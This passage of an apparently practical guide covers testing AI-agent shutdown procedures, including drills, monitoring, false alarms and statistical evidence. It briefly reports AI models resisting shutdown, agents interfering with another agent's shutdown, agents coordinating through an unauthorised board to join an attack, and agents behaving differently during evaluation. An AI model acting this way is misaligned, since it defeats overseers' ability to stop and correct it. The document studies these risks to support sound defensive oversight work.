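Fault injection can also show whether the test can detect a failed stop. An engineer secretly excludes one of the 40 sessions from the pause and lets a colleague run the test as usual. If the colleague reports a pass, the measurement failed to detect a running session, and earlier passes are weak evidence that every session stopped.

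### What is different about AI

A company may change its agent every week, whereas the parts of a reactor's trip system may stay the same for years. A new model, a longer list of tools or an edited instruction can lead to activity that the last test didn't cover. California's order of September 2026 calls for advice on verifying shutdown mechanisms "on an ongoing basis", according to the Financial Express. The tests of one session and one credential take only minutes, so the company could run them automatically with every new version. The total number of tests it needs depends on how much confidence it wants.

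Software is also easy to copy, which makes an agent harder to stop, because a second copy can start in seconds on a machine that nobody is watching. But copying makes testing easier. The invoice company can make a complete copy of its agent, overload it, cut its connections and delete it afterwards, whereas nobody can build a spare reactor to see whether its breakers fail.

Agents may also behave differently together than alone. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages through an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reasonably concludes that testing agents one at a time isn't enough. It recommends running a "stand-down drill" with the agents working as a team, and giving them no access to an organisation's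 systems until the drill has shown that they can no longer reach anything.

The largest difference is that the system may react to the stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. The Financial Express reports that Knecht and colleagues found that AI agents sometimes interfere with the shutdown of another agent. Both studies took place in controlled settings and don't show how an agent that pays invoices would behave. The company doesn't have to know how its agent would react, as long as the stop works regardless.

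A system can pass the test only if engineers can stop it without the model's cooperation. A message asking the agent to stop does not count as a way to stop it, even if the agent complies in every trial, because the agent may misread the message, receive it too late or carry on working. The company can still send a message first so that the agent can finish its bookkeeping, but the test begins when the engineer cuts off the agent's access.

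Good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence, because agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn. The engineers can avoid this problem by temporarily replacing the model with a simple program that ignores every message and tries to send one cent every second. If the stop works on that program, it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

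This stand-in keeps trying to run, but it won't look for a way around the stop. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them. An engineer should therefore log in with the agent's own credentials and try to open the page that pauses sessions, the page that issues keys and the logs that record the test. If she can change any of them, the agent could too. This is probably enough for the invoice company, but a frontier developer would also need skilled people to spend days looking for weaknesses, because its models may be good at finding them.

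### A test copy or the live system

On a test copy, engineers can run the dangerous tests as often as they like, at double load and with half the network missing. But a copy contains only what its builders knew about, so it won't include the accountant's program. It probably also has new keys, an idle queue and a simulated bank that responds without errors. If the company tests only the copy, it may end up with a stop that works there but fails on the running system.

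Tests on the live system interrupt work that depends on the agent, and a faulty stop may leave the accounts in disorder.

After Salem, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced the same choice. It decided that testing the trip system on a shut-down plant was not enough, and required functional tests while reactors were on line. If operators can test a reactor's trip system while it is producing power, a company that pays invoices has a weak case for saying its service is too important to test while it is running.

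The invoice company could run all seven tests on a copy of the system, then repeat on the live system any that passed and would do little damage. Stopping one live session on a Tuesday afternoon affects almost nobody. Pausing all 40 sessions for 70 minutes late in the evening delays some payments until the next morning, which most suppliers won't notice. The company can test the loss of the scheduling software on the copy alone, unless it can isolate a single live server. It should test the full stop on the live system at least once before relying on it, because the engineers will encounter the real bank's queue only there.

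The company must also decide whether to announce the tests. If the engineers know the date, they may renew old keys, close forgotten sessions and restart the scheduler the evening before. They may only mean to tidy up, but the reviewer will then be testing the system in a state it is rarely in. The reviewer can detect this by saving the list of sessions and keys on the day of the announcement and comparing it with the list on the day of the test.

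An unannounced test shows the system in its usual state, but it can also cause harm. The bank may treat the sudden halt in activity, or the one-cent payments, as fraud and freeze the company's accounts. An engineer who doesn't know about the test may mistake the paused sessions for a fault and restart them. If a real fault occurs during the test, nobody will be able to tell which alarms the test caused.

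A compromise is to announce a two-week window and let the reviewer choose the hour. One manager and the bank's fraud desk know the exact time, and the manager can call off the test if something else goes wrong. For the most destructive tests, such as revoking every credential, the company should tell everyone involved the exact time. It can learn how long replacing the credentials takes without surprising anyone, and a mistake could leave it unable to pay its suppliers for days.

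## Testing the people who decide and act

The invoice company's engineers now know that the pause works when one of them gives the command at an agreed moment. In a real incident at night, the duty officer first has to notice that something is wrong and decide to give the command.

### Why nobody orders the stop

In 340 of the incidents that Perez analysed, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. A duty officer might also hold back, for several likely reasons.

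Early evidence is usually ambiguous. Two payments to the same supplier could be a fault or two instalments, and the person deciding whether to shut the system down will know more in five minutes. That will still be true five minutes later, so she can always find a reason to wait.

A false stop may also be worse for her than a late one. If she pauses the agent for nothing, 40 sessions stand idle and everyone knows she did it, whereas she shares the blame for a late stop with the people who built the agent.

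She may doubt her authority because she has never seen a colleague pause all 40 sessions, even though the procedure lets her do so without asking anyone. Governments can have the same doubt. In September 2026, the British peer Lord Clement-Jones argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). The government rejected his proposal to create that power. A drill can reveal uncertainty about who may give the order, but resolving it requires a rule or a law.

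Trust in the agent grows too. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that forms when people rely on a system more than the evidence justifies. Each satisfactory use makes them rely on it a little more, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The paper synthesizes other people's research, and its curve of rising reliance is an illustration, not a measurement. But a duty officer who has watched the agent pay 100,000 invoices correctly may well suspect an error in the duplicate counter before she suspects one in the agent.

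She may also have stopped taking alerts seriously, because nearly all of them have been false.

### What false alarms do to responders

A monitor can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful sessions but also flags 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 sessions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
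|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All sessions | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

There are about 21 false alarms for each true one (1,998 / 95), so an alert has only a 4.5 percent chance of being real. The monitor rarely flags a harmless session, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

If each of the invoice company's sessions lasts an hour, the agent runs 960 a day and the monitor raises about 20 alerts, roughly one of them real. The duty officer gets about seven in an eight-hour shift. If she dismissed every alert without looking, she would be right 95 percent of the time. If the alerts are independent, a run of 20 will include no real ones about two times in five, so she could easily go a whole day without a reason to take them seriously.

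If each alert took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for dismissing it, seven alerts would take up almost half of the duty officer's shift, which is just about possible. A developer with 100,000 sessions a day would get an alert every 41 seconds. With ten responders on duty at all times, each alert could get less than seven minutes of one person's time. If a proper check takes longer, alerts pile up, the 30 minutes run out, and the developer pauses agents that nobody has looked at. The responders can avoid this by dismissing alerts faster, but then the rule no longer protects anyone. OpenAI applies its rule only to its most severe alerts, which should be far fewer, but the published accounts don't give the number.

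Improving the monitor's catch rate hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught every harmful session, it would still raise 20 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the share of harmless sessions it flags from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would reduce that to about two.

The company could also let the monitor pause the flagged session automatically while the duty officer investigates. About 19 false pauses a day, of half an hour each, would take up 9.6 of 960 daily session-hours, or 1 percent. With 21 false alarms for each true one, pausing first is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than 21 times as much as a delayed one. The company earlier estimated that it costs fifty times as much.

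The company should test the monitor and the responders together. If the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful sessions, but tired staff recognise only 60 percent of the real alerts, the company catches 57 percent of harmful sessions. It can measure this combined rate by mixing harmless test sessions that look harmful in with the ordinary ones. The test sessions have to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. At one a day, collecting 30 results would take a month.

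### Checklists and tests of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss ways to check this, which range from auditors' checklists to experiments. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time, and researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions.

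The checklist items below follow the paper's examples, and the tests apply its proposal to a system like the payment agent:

| Checklist item | What a "yes" establishes | A test of the same duty |
|---|---|---|
| A stop button lets the overseer intervene | The button exists | Start a fault during her shift and record whether and when she uses the button |
| Someone has made the overseer aware that people trust AI output too much | She has heard the warning | Mix wrong outputs with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones she accepts |
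| The overseer has had adequate training in the system's limits | She attended the course | Give the system a task beyond its limits and see whether she notices |

Checklists are easy to use, but a company can complete one without having effective oversight. They can also grow indefinitely, because an auditor could always add questions about details such as the overseer's skills or the length of her shift.

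Tests measure performance directly, but they cost much more and need people trained in psychology or in research on how people use computers. A result from one setting may not apply in another. For example, watching a self-driving car takes hours of vigilance, while reviewing loan decisions takes ethical judgement. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, since the software and the staff change. Researchers may need many studies to learn which design of oversight works best.

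Langer and colleagues also point out that some duties have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. It is also hard to measure whether someone remains aware of her own bias. Without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one, while small companies may hesitate to use AI because they can't tell whether they comply.

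A stop is easier to test than most of these duties because the bank's record shows whether and when the payments ended. Nobody has to agree first on what good oversight is. The company can prevent excuses by writing down the pass criterion before the test.

The paper suggests combining checklists with tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. For stop procedures, this could miss the worst cases, because a checklist can give a clear result without showing whether the procedure would work. The invoice company has a stop button, but its duty officer turned out to lack permission to press it. It would be better to test the overseers of any system that can do serious damage, whatever the checklist shows. Langer and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't try out either approach.

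### How Boeing tested an assumption about pilots

A test with real people can still miss problems if it leaves out what makes their task hard. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Pilots could counter each push with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would push again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. To stop MCAS permanently, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the motor it used.

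The aircraft therefore had a stop, and Boeing assumed that pilots would know when to use it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption while the accident investigations were still going on. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the memorised procedure. On this basis, Boeing rated the failure "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements for the design, procedures and training would be.

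Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose going down.

But the engineers had produced the movement directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause it. On the real flights, the bad reading also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and it set off warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the one problem that mattered among several alarms, and three crews with the same kind of fault responded differently:

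| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Noticed the automatic movements and used the cutout switches. Turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut it out again | Flew on by adjusting the trim by hand, and landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 people |
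| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Apparently used the cutout switches after the second movement, but had to keep pulling on the column. Later apparently turned the motor back on | MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people |

On the Ethiopian flight, the switches seem to have cut power to the motor, but this did not make the aircraft safe. The nose-down setting remained, and the crew had to counter it by hand. Four months earlier, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a flight manual change that told pilots to use the switches and leave them in the cutout position, but improving the written procedure was evidently not enough.

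The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions didn't adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. It was working from preliminary information and didn't determine the causes of the crashes or single out Boeing. The FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on multiple alerts, and Boeing used them for all its models. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that the methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing how pilots respond and to make them part of approving new aircraft.

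Response times in an AI procedure are often assumptions of the same kind. The invoice company has only guessed how long its staff need to detect a fault and decide what to do. A reviewer who tested those guesses by timing the duty officer's response to a single duplicate-payment alert would repeat Boeing's mistake, because a real database fault would trigger much more than that alert. The accounting program would report errors, suppliers would send emails, the bank's fraud desk might call, and the alert she needed could be the fifth on her list.

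The reviewer should therefore create the underlying fault and let it produce the symptoms. For example, she can corrupt the invoice database on a test copy and let every alarm that depends on it go off. The alarms may arrive in an order nobody expected, which is worth knowing.

Pilots have more training than the duty officer and far less time, so the company can't use the comparison to predict how long she will take. But it does show that a company can get a reassuring test result and still know very little about how people will respond to the real failure.

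### How nuclear plants test whole crews

Nuclear regulators expect a more demanding test. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out what NRC staff look for when a company applies to build or run a reactor. One requirement is integrated system validation, in which operators handle events on a full simulator and the company measures whether the equipment, software and people together perform as they should. If they miss a performance criterion, the company has to record and assess the problem.

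The choice of scenarios makes this test hard to pass by luck. Under the NRC's criteria, a company shouldn't favour events that it expects to end well, that are easy to set up, or that are textbook cases for its procedures. It must include events in which operators start a protective action by hand and events in which they supervise an important automatic system. Some events must overload the operators. Others must have a long quiet period followed by a sudden flood of signals, roughly what the invoice company's night shift would experience. Where possible, the company should also reproduce night work, noise and poor lighting.

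Some events should also be ones the written steps don't cover. The NRC gives the example of a leak between two parts of a reactor's cooling system when the radiation monitors that would reveal it have failed. The remaining signs are small changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes, so the operators have to use their understanding of the plant to work out what is wrong. The equivalent at the invoice company would be duplicate payments on a night when the duplicate counter isn't working.

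The criteria also call for situations designed to lead operators into mistakes, to see whether they can recover. The invoice company could show the duty officer two nearly identical agents, wait for her to pause the wrong one and see how soon she notices.

Each scenario needs a script exact enough that another crew would face the same events. The script covers the starting conditions, the failures, the number of staff, what data the observers collect and when the test ends. Because testers play everyone outside the control room, they prepare answers to the questions operators are likely to ask. If a task takes place elsewhere, the test has to include delays such as the time needed to put on protective clothing. An AI company could easily forget equivalent delays, such as the four minutes an engineer at home needs to find his laptop and log in.

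### A tabletop exercise and a drill

Unlike a tabletop exercise, in which staff only talk, a drill has them carry out the procedure on a live or realistic test system. The invoice company needs both, but for different purposes:

| | Tabletop exercise | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The duty officer, managers and perhaps the bank, at an agreed time | Whoever is on shift |
| How staff learn of the fault | A facilitator tells them | They have to notice it |
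| What it can reveal | Disagreement about who decides, missing plans, conflicting aims | Missed alerts, hesitation, tools that don't work, real times |
| What it can't reveal | How long anything takes | How staff would handle the many events it didn't include |
| Cost | Two hours and a room | Weeks of preparation and some risk |

A tabletop exercise doesn't test detection, because the facilitator announces that something is wrong. It also removes the pressure against stopping, so the duty officer can say "I'd pause all 40 sessions" without worrying that the finance director will be angry in the morning. The company should still begin with a tabletop, because there is no point in surprising the night shift with a question that its managers can't answer in a planned discussion.

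The reviewer writes a drill scenario that the staff haven't seen and chooses a night within an agreed period. The duty officer works at her own desk with her usual screens and login, but engineers have connected her to a test copy of the agent, so neither her commands nor the fault can affect real payments. A second officer, who isn't part of the drill, watches the live agent. One manager can end the drill at any time with an agreed phrase.

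The reviewer then adds complications of the kind that real incidents produce:

| Complication | How to arrange it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker is out of reach | An observer takes the duty officer out of the room just before the fault | Whether the shift engineer takes over after three minutes, as the procedure provides |
| A phone number is wrong | The drill copy of the procedure gives a number that reaches an observer | How long staff take to find the right one |
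| The evidence is ambiguous | The first two "duplicates" are genuine instalments, and the next thirty aren't | What the duty officer checks, and when she stops checking |
| Someone wants the agent to keep running | The finance director phones and asks for ten more minutes | Whether she gives them to him |

It is better to use one or two of these at a time. If all four happen at once and the stop takes an hour, nobody will know which one caused the delay.

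Some drills should also contain no real fault. If every drill has one, staff learn that pausing is always the right answer, and the company never finds out how often they would pause when nothing is wrong.

Two observers, one beside the duty officer and one watching the bank's simulated record, write down what happens and when. Their combined timing sheet might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
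| 02:10 | The agent pays an invoice twice |
| 02:12 | It pays a second invoice twice, so staff must now start the procedure |
| 02:19 | The duty officer opens the alert |
| 02:22 | She phones the shift engineer and reaches a wrong number |
| 02:31 | She finds the right number, but he doesn't answer |
| 02:36 | She orders the pause |
| 02:37 | The last payment leaves |

Detection took 9 minutes, the decision 17 and execution 1. At full speed, the agent could have sent 3,240 payments in those 27 minutes, including 2,040 during the decision.

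The sheet shows that she spent 14 minutes trying to reach a man whose permission she didn't need, but not why. The staff should describe the night in their own words soon afterwards, before anyone shows them the times. She might say she was afraid to act alone, in which case she needs practice and a manager who supports her. Or she might say she wanted to know whether someone was working on the database that night, and the company could fix that by putting the maintenance calendar on her screen.

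The discussion works only if people can be honest. If the company uses the timing sheet to discipline the duty officer, the next shift will give guarded, less truthful explanations for its delays. The reviewer should enter each problem in the findings log, including problems with tools or training.

One drill shows how one shift behaved on one night. Suppose six drills with different staff give decision times of 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 31 minutes. The company can't choose who will be on duty during a real fault, so it should plan for at least the slowest result, 31 minutes or 3,720 payments, rather than the average of 11.5 minutes or 1,380 payments. It should also find out why the slowest drill took so long.

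### AI emergency exercises in 2025 and 2026

Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that AI developers write escalation protocols and train with them regularly. Since then, most exercises with published results have been tabletop scenarios about national crises, in which nobody had to stop a real system.

RAND, an American research institute, ran one of the exercises closest to this subject. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the scenario, they first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from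 RAND and elsewhere.

The participants wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the United States could carry out a coordinated shutdown. They asked for a list of infrastructure to disconnect first, manual backups, and a plan prepared before the crisis. They also found it hard to choose a response before they knew who was behind the attack. They wanted to deter China if it was responsible, but they wanted its help if the attacker was a rogue AI. Some measures, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense in either case. A company could write the first steps of its procedure so that staff can take them before they understand the cause.

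A similar series consisted of one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. RAND Europe developed it with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional state-backed AI model for cyberattacks. A rival model with published weights appeared in the second half, which took away most of the governments' leverage. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) that participants without agreed triggers spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Participants also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

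These findings come from role-play discussions in which the scenario writers decided what information was missing. They are good evidence that officials noticed gaps in their plans, but they can't show how quickly a government would act.

Other exercises dealt with AI but not with stopping it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, run between June 2025 and April 2026, about a foreign campaign to exploit public anger over AI. In April 2026, the US Army brought 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon to discuss using AI agents to defend its networks, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. One general left with 19 points for improvement, but the Army's account doesn't list them. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*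 reports that members and staff of two US House committees practised responding to AI-backed attacks on ports, railways and airports.

The developers have published much less. OpenAI told Axios in October 2026 that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Ya Libnan's reprint, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). That sounds like a tabletop exercise, but OpenAI disclosed no participants, times or findings. Anthropic declined to comment.

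The British government plans its largest home defence exercise in decades for 2027, with ministers and hundreds of officials responding to simulated cyberattacks and other threats, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. The announcement includes nothing about stopping an AI system. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries from public information, lists emergency response and cross-border exercises among the clearest gaps in those countries' preparations.

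By the end of November 2026, no AI developer appeared to have published the results of a drill in which the staff on an ordinary shift had to notice a fault and stop a running system. No government appeared to have published an exercise in which officials ordered such a stop and someone timed it. A company that wants to know realistically how long its own people take to decide will have to measure it.

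## Deciding whether the evidence is enough and when to test again

The invoice company now has a log of the gaps people found, test results from the running system, and times from six drills. The finance director has to decide whether this evidence is enough to let the agent pay suppliers. To do that, she has to estimate how many gaps people missed and how long a passed test remains good evidence.

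### Estimating the gaps nobody found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

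Suppose two reviewers separately read the first draft of the payment procedure. The first finds 12 gaps, the second finds 10, and 6 gaps are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, so she seems to catch about half of all gaps. If her 10 gaps are half of the total, the total is 20:

total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of gaps each reviewer found, and *m* is the number both found. Together they found 16 different gaps, so about 4 remain.

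With numbers this small, one shared gap more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the lists shared 5 gaps, the estimate would be 24 in total and 7 remaining. If they shared 7, it would be 17 in total and 2 remaining. Somebody therefore has to decide carefully whether "the backup doesn't answer" and "the backup's number is out of date" are the same gap.

The formula fails completely if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this:

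total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Chapman's version estimates 19.4 gaps in the payment procedure. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated 48 kinds of two-person code inspection, 1,000 times each, and found Chapman's version the best of six methods for deciding whether to inspect a document again. The rule was to reinspect if the inspectors had found less than a fixed share of the estimated total. The thresholds tested were 57 percent, which is the average share that inspections find in practice, and 70 percent. The two reviewers at the invoice company found 16 of an estimated 20 gaps, or 80 percent, so the procedure would pass at either threshold.

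It might pass wrongly if the reviewers think alike. Suppose the procedure really has 40 gaps, and both reviewers find most of the easy ones and few of the hard ones:

| | Actual gaps | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy gaps (each reviewer finds 80 percent) | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Hard gaps (each reviewer finds 10 percent) | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| All gaps | 40 | 18 | 13 |

The estimate is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The reviewers have found 23 different gaps, so the finance director would expect 2 more, but 17 remain. The reviewers share so many gaps because they both noticed the easy ones, and this overlap makes them look thorough.

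The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reads only the text and the other checks only the system's settings, they will find few of the same gaps, even if together they find almost all of them. The company would then do an unnecessary review, which is much less harmful than leaving a gap in a shutdown procedure unnoticed.

In practice, estimates of the remaining gaps are usually too low. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tried several estimators on software documents with known defects, and none gave satisfactory results with fewer than four reviewers. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation, the typical result of Chapman's version ranged from correct to 93 percent too low, and it was worst when the two inspectors rarely found the same defect. The company therefore shouldn't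 launch just because the estimate is small, although a large estimate is still a reason for another review.

With four or more reviewers, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for easy and hard defects. In its simplest form, it adds a share of the gaps that only one reviewer noticed:

total = *D* + *f* × (*k* − 1) / *k*

*D* is the number of different gaps found, *f* is the number that only one reviewer found, and *k* is the number of reviewers. If four reviewers find 18 different gaps, and 8 of those are on only one reviewer's list, the estimate is 18 + 8 × 3/4 = 24. Even with four or five reviewers, the individual estimates varied a lot.

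AI models would be cheap extra reviewers, but they share blind spots, so their lists would probably overlap too much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that the panel was worth is

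9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, but nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

Other studies have also found that AI models' judgments overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that choosing models from different families or varying the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studied the task closest to reviewing a procedure. It found that three AI reviewers of the same scientific paper often raised such similar criticisms that the second and third added little. None of these studies used shutdown procedures, but they are a good reason not to run the capture-recapture formula on two models' lists.

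### What two hospital teams missed

In 2009, two teams in the same English hospital trust did roughly what the invoice company's reviewers did. Each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

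Together, the teams named 83 different failures. If either hospital had relied only on its own team, it would have missed 33 that the other team named. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147, which would leave 64 that neither team named. The estimate is rough because the teams were imagining what could go wrong, and nobody had confirmed that every failure they listed was real.

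In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then compared the lists with 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were doses that staff had failed to give, the most common type of incident in the records.

The overlap between the lists could not have revealed this, because if both teams overlook missed doses, the omission changes none of the three numbers in the formula. An estimate of 64 further failures indicates that the lists are incomplete, but it does not show that the most frequent failure is missing from them.

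Reported incidents are an incomplete record too, since staff don't report everything. But they come from a different source than the teams' own knowledge, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that such teams probably need other sources. The invoice company could check whether the findings log covers every payment fault of the past three years, including those from before it had an agent. If a common fault is missing, the reviewers should look for others like it before they calculate anything.

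### What a second check adds

Companies often have one person check another's work. For example, a second engineer might confirm that the bank has refused every key. Suppose each engineer would miss 10 percent of the keys that still work. If their mistakes were independent, only 1 percent of those keys would get past both. But the second engineer may look at the same screen as the first, or check less carefully because she trusts her colleague.

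In a 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear plants, Swain and Guttmann gave formulas for successive tasks that depend on each other. As Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, explain, they all have the same form:

chance that the second person fails if the first has failed = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *k* is the second person's failure rate when she works independently, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With *k* at 10 percent, the results are:

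| Dependence | *a* | Share of the first engineer's misses that the second also misses | Share of all problems that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, finding a better second engineer hardly helps. Even one who missed only 1 percent of problems when working alone would still miss 50.5 percent of those her colleague had missed. Making the current second engineer less dependent would help the company far more. Moving from high to moderate dependence would reduce the share of her colleague's missed problems that she also misses from 55 to 23 percent.

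Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the weights in the table and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to measure dependence from the errors of student operators on a nuclear simulator. Their estimates of *a* for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 percent. Each estimate came from at most 16 trials, with only one or two in which both actions failed, which is too little data to replace the old weights.

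The same data suggest that dependence is weaker when people perform the two actions on different parts of the control display. The finding is tentative, but the company can easily act on it. The first engineer could check the keys on the company's administration page, and the second could check them in the bank's record without seeing her colleague's result.

### What passed tests prove

Suppose engineers have tested the pause 59 times and it has worked every time. If it really failed in 5 percent of cases, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be

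0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5 percent. Statisticians would therefore give 5 percent as the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. With *n* passes and no failures, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For small numbers of tests, the exact bound is somewhat lower than 3/*n*:

| Tests in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with them (95 percent bound) |
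|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A procedure that fails more than a third of the time could therefore still pass six drills in a row. The company's own six drills are weaker evidence, because in one of them the duty officer took 31 minutes to decide. If the company counts that drill as a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 58 percent.

Drills are good for finding gaps, since a single one can reveal a wrong telephone number. But a company that held one every week would need more than a year to reach 59 drills and almost six years to reach 299. Engineers can run 299 automatic pauses on a test copy in one night, which gives much better evidence about the pause command but no evidence about whether the duty officer will use it.

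Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the same bound for safety tests of AI models and gives the figure of 299. The bound holds only if the tests are approximately independent and resemble real use. The 299 pauses in one night would fail both conditions. They would all happen with the same settings, load and date, so none of them could reveal the accountant's program that restarts the agent at the end of the month.

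One hard test can provide more evidence than many easy ones. Suppose a badly built stop would fail a test at double load nine times in ten, while a sound one would fail it one time in ten. If the finance director first thinks the stop is equally likely to be sound or badly built, one pass would make the odds nine to one that it is sound. Kaur calculates that ordinary tests would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that the failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Repeating a test that sound and badly built stops pass equally often, such as pausing an idle session, adds no evidence.

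Nobody has measured how often good and bad stops pass such tests, so the company can't calculate the odds for its own system. It can still use the idea to choose tests. Before each test, the reviewer should ask which faults would make the stop fail it, and drop the test if she can't name any.

### How often to test a stop

A stop that worked in January may be broken by June without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it in normal operation. Engineers who work on industrial safety systems call this a hidden failure, and they look for it with a proof test, a periodic check that the safety function still works. If hidden failures occur at a steady rate of λ per year and tests take place every *T* years, the average chance that the stop is broken when somebody needs it is approximately

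λ × *T* / 2

The formula divides by two because, on average, a failure happens halfway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval. At 0.2 hidden failures a year, yearly tests give 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1, so the stop would be broken in one emergency out of ten. Quarterly tests give 0.025, or one in forty.

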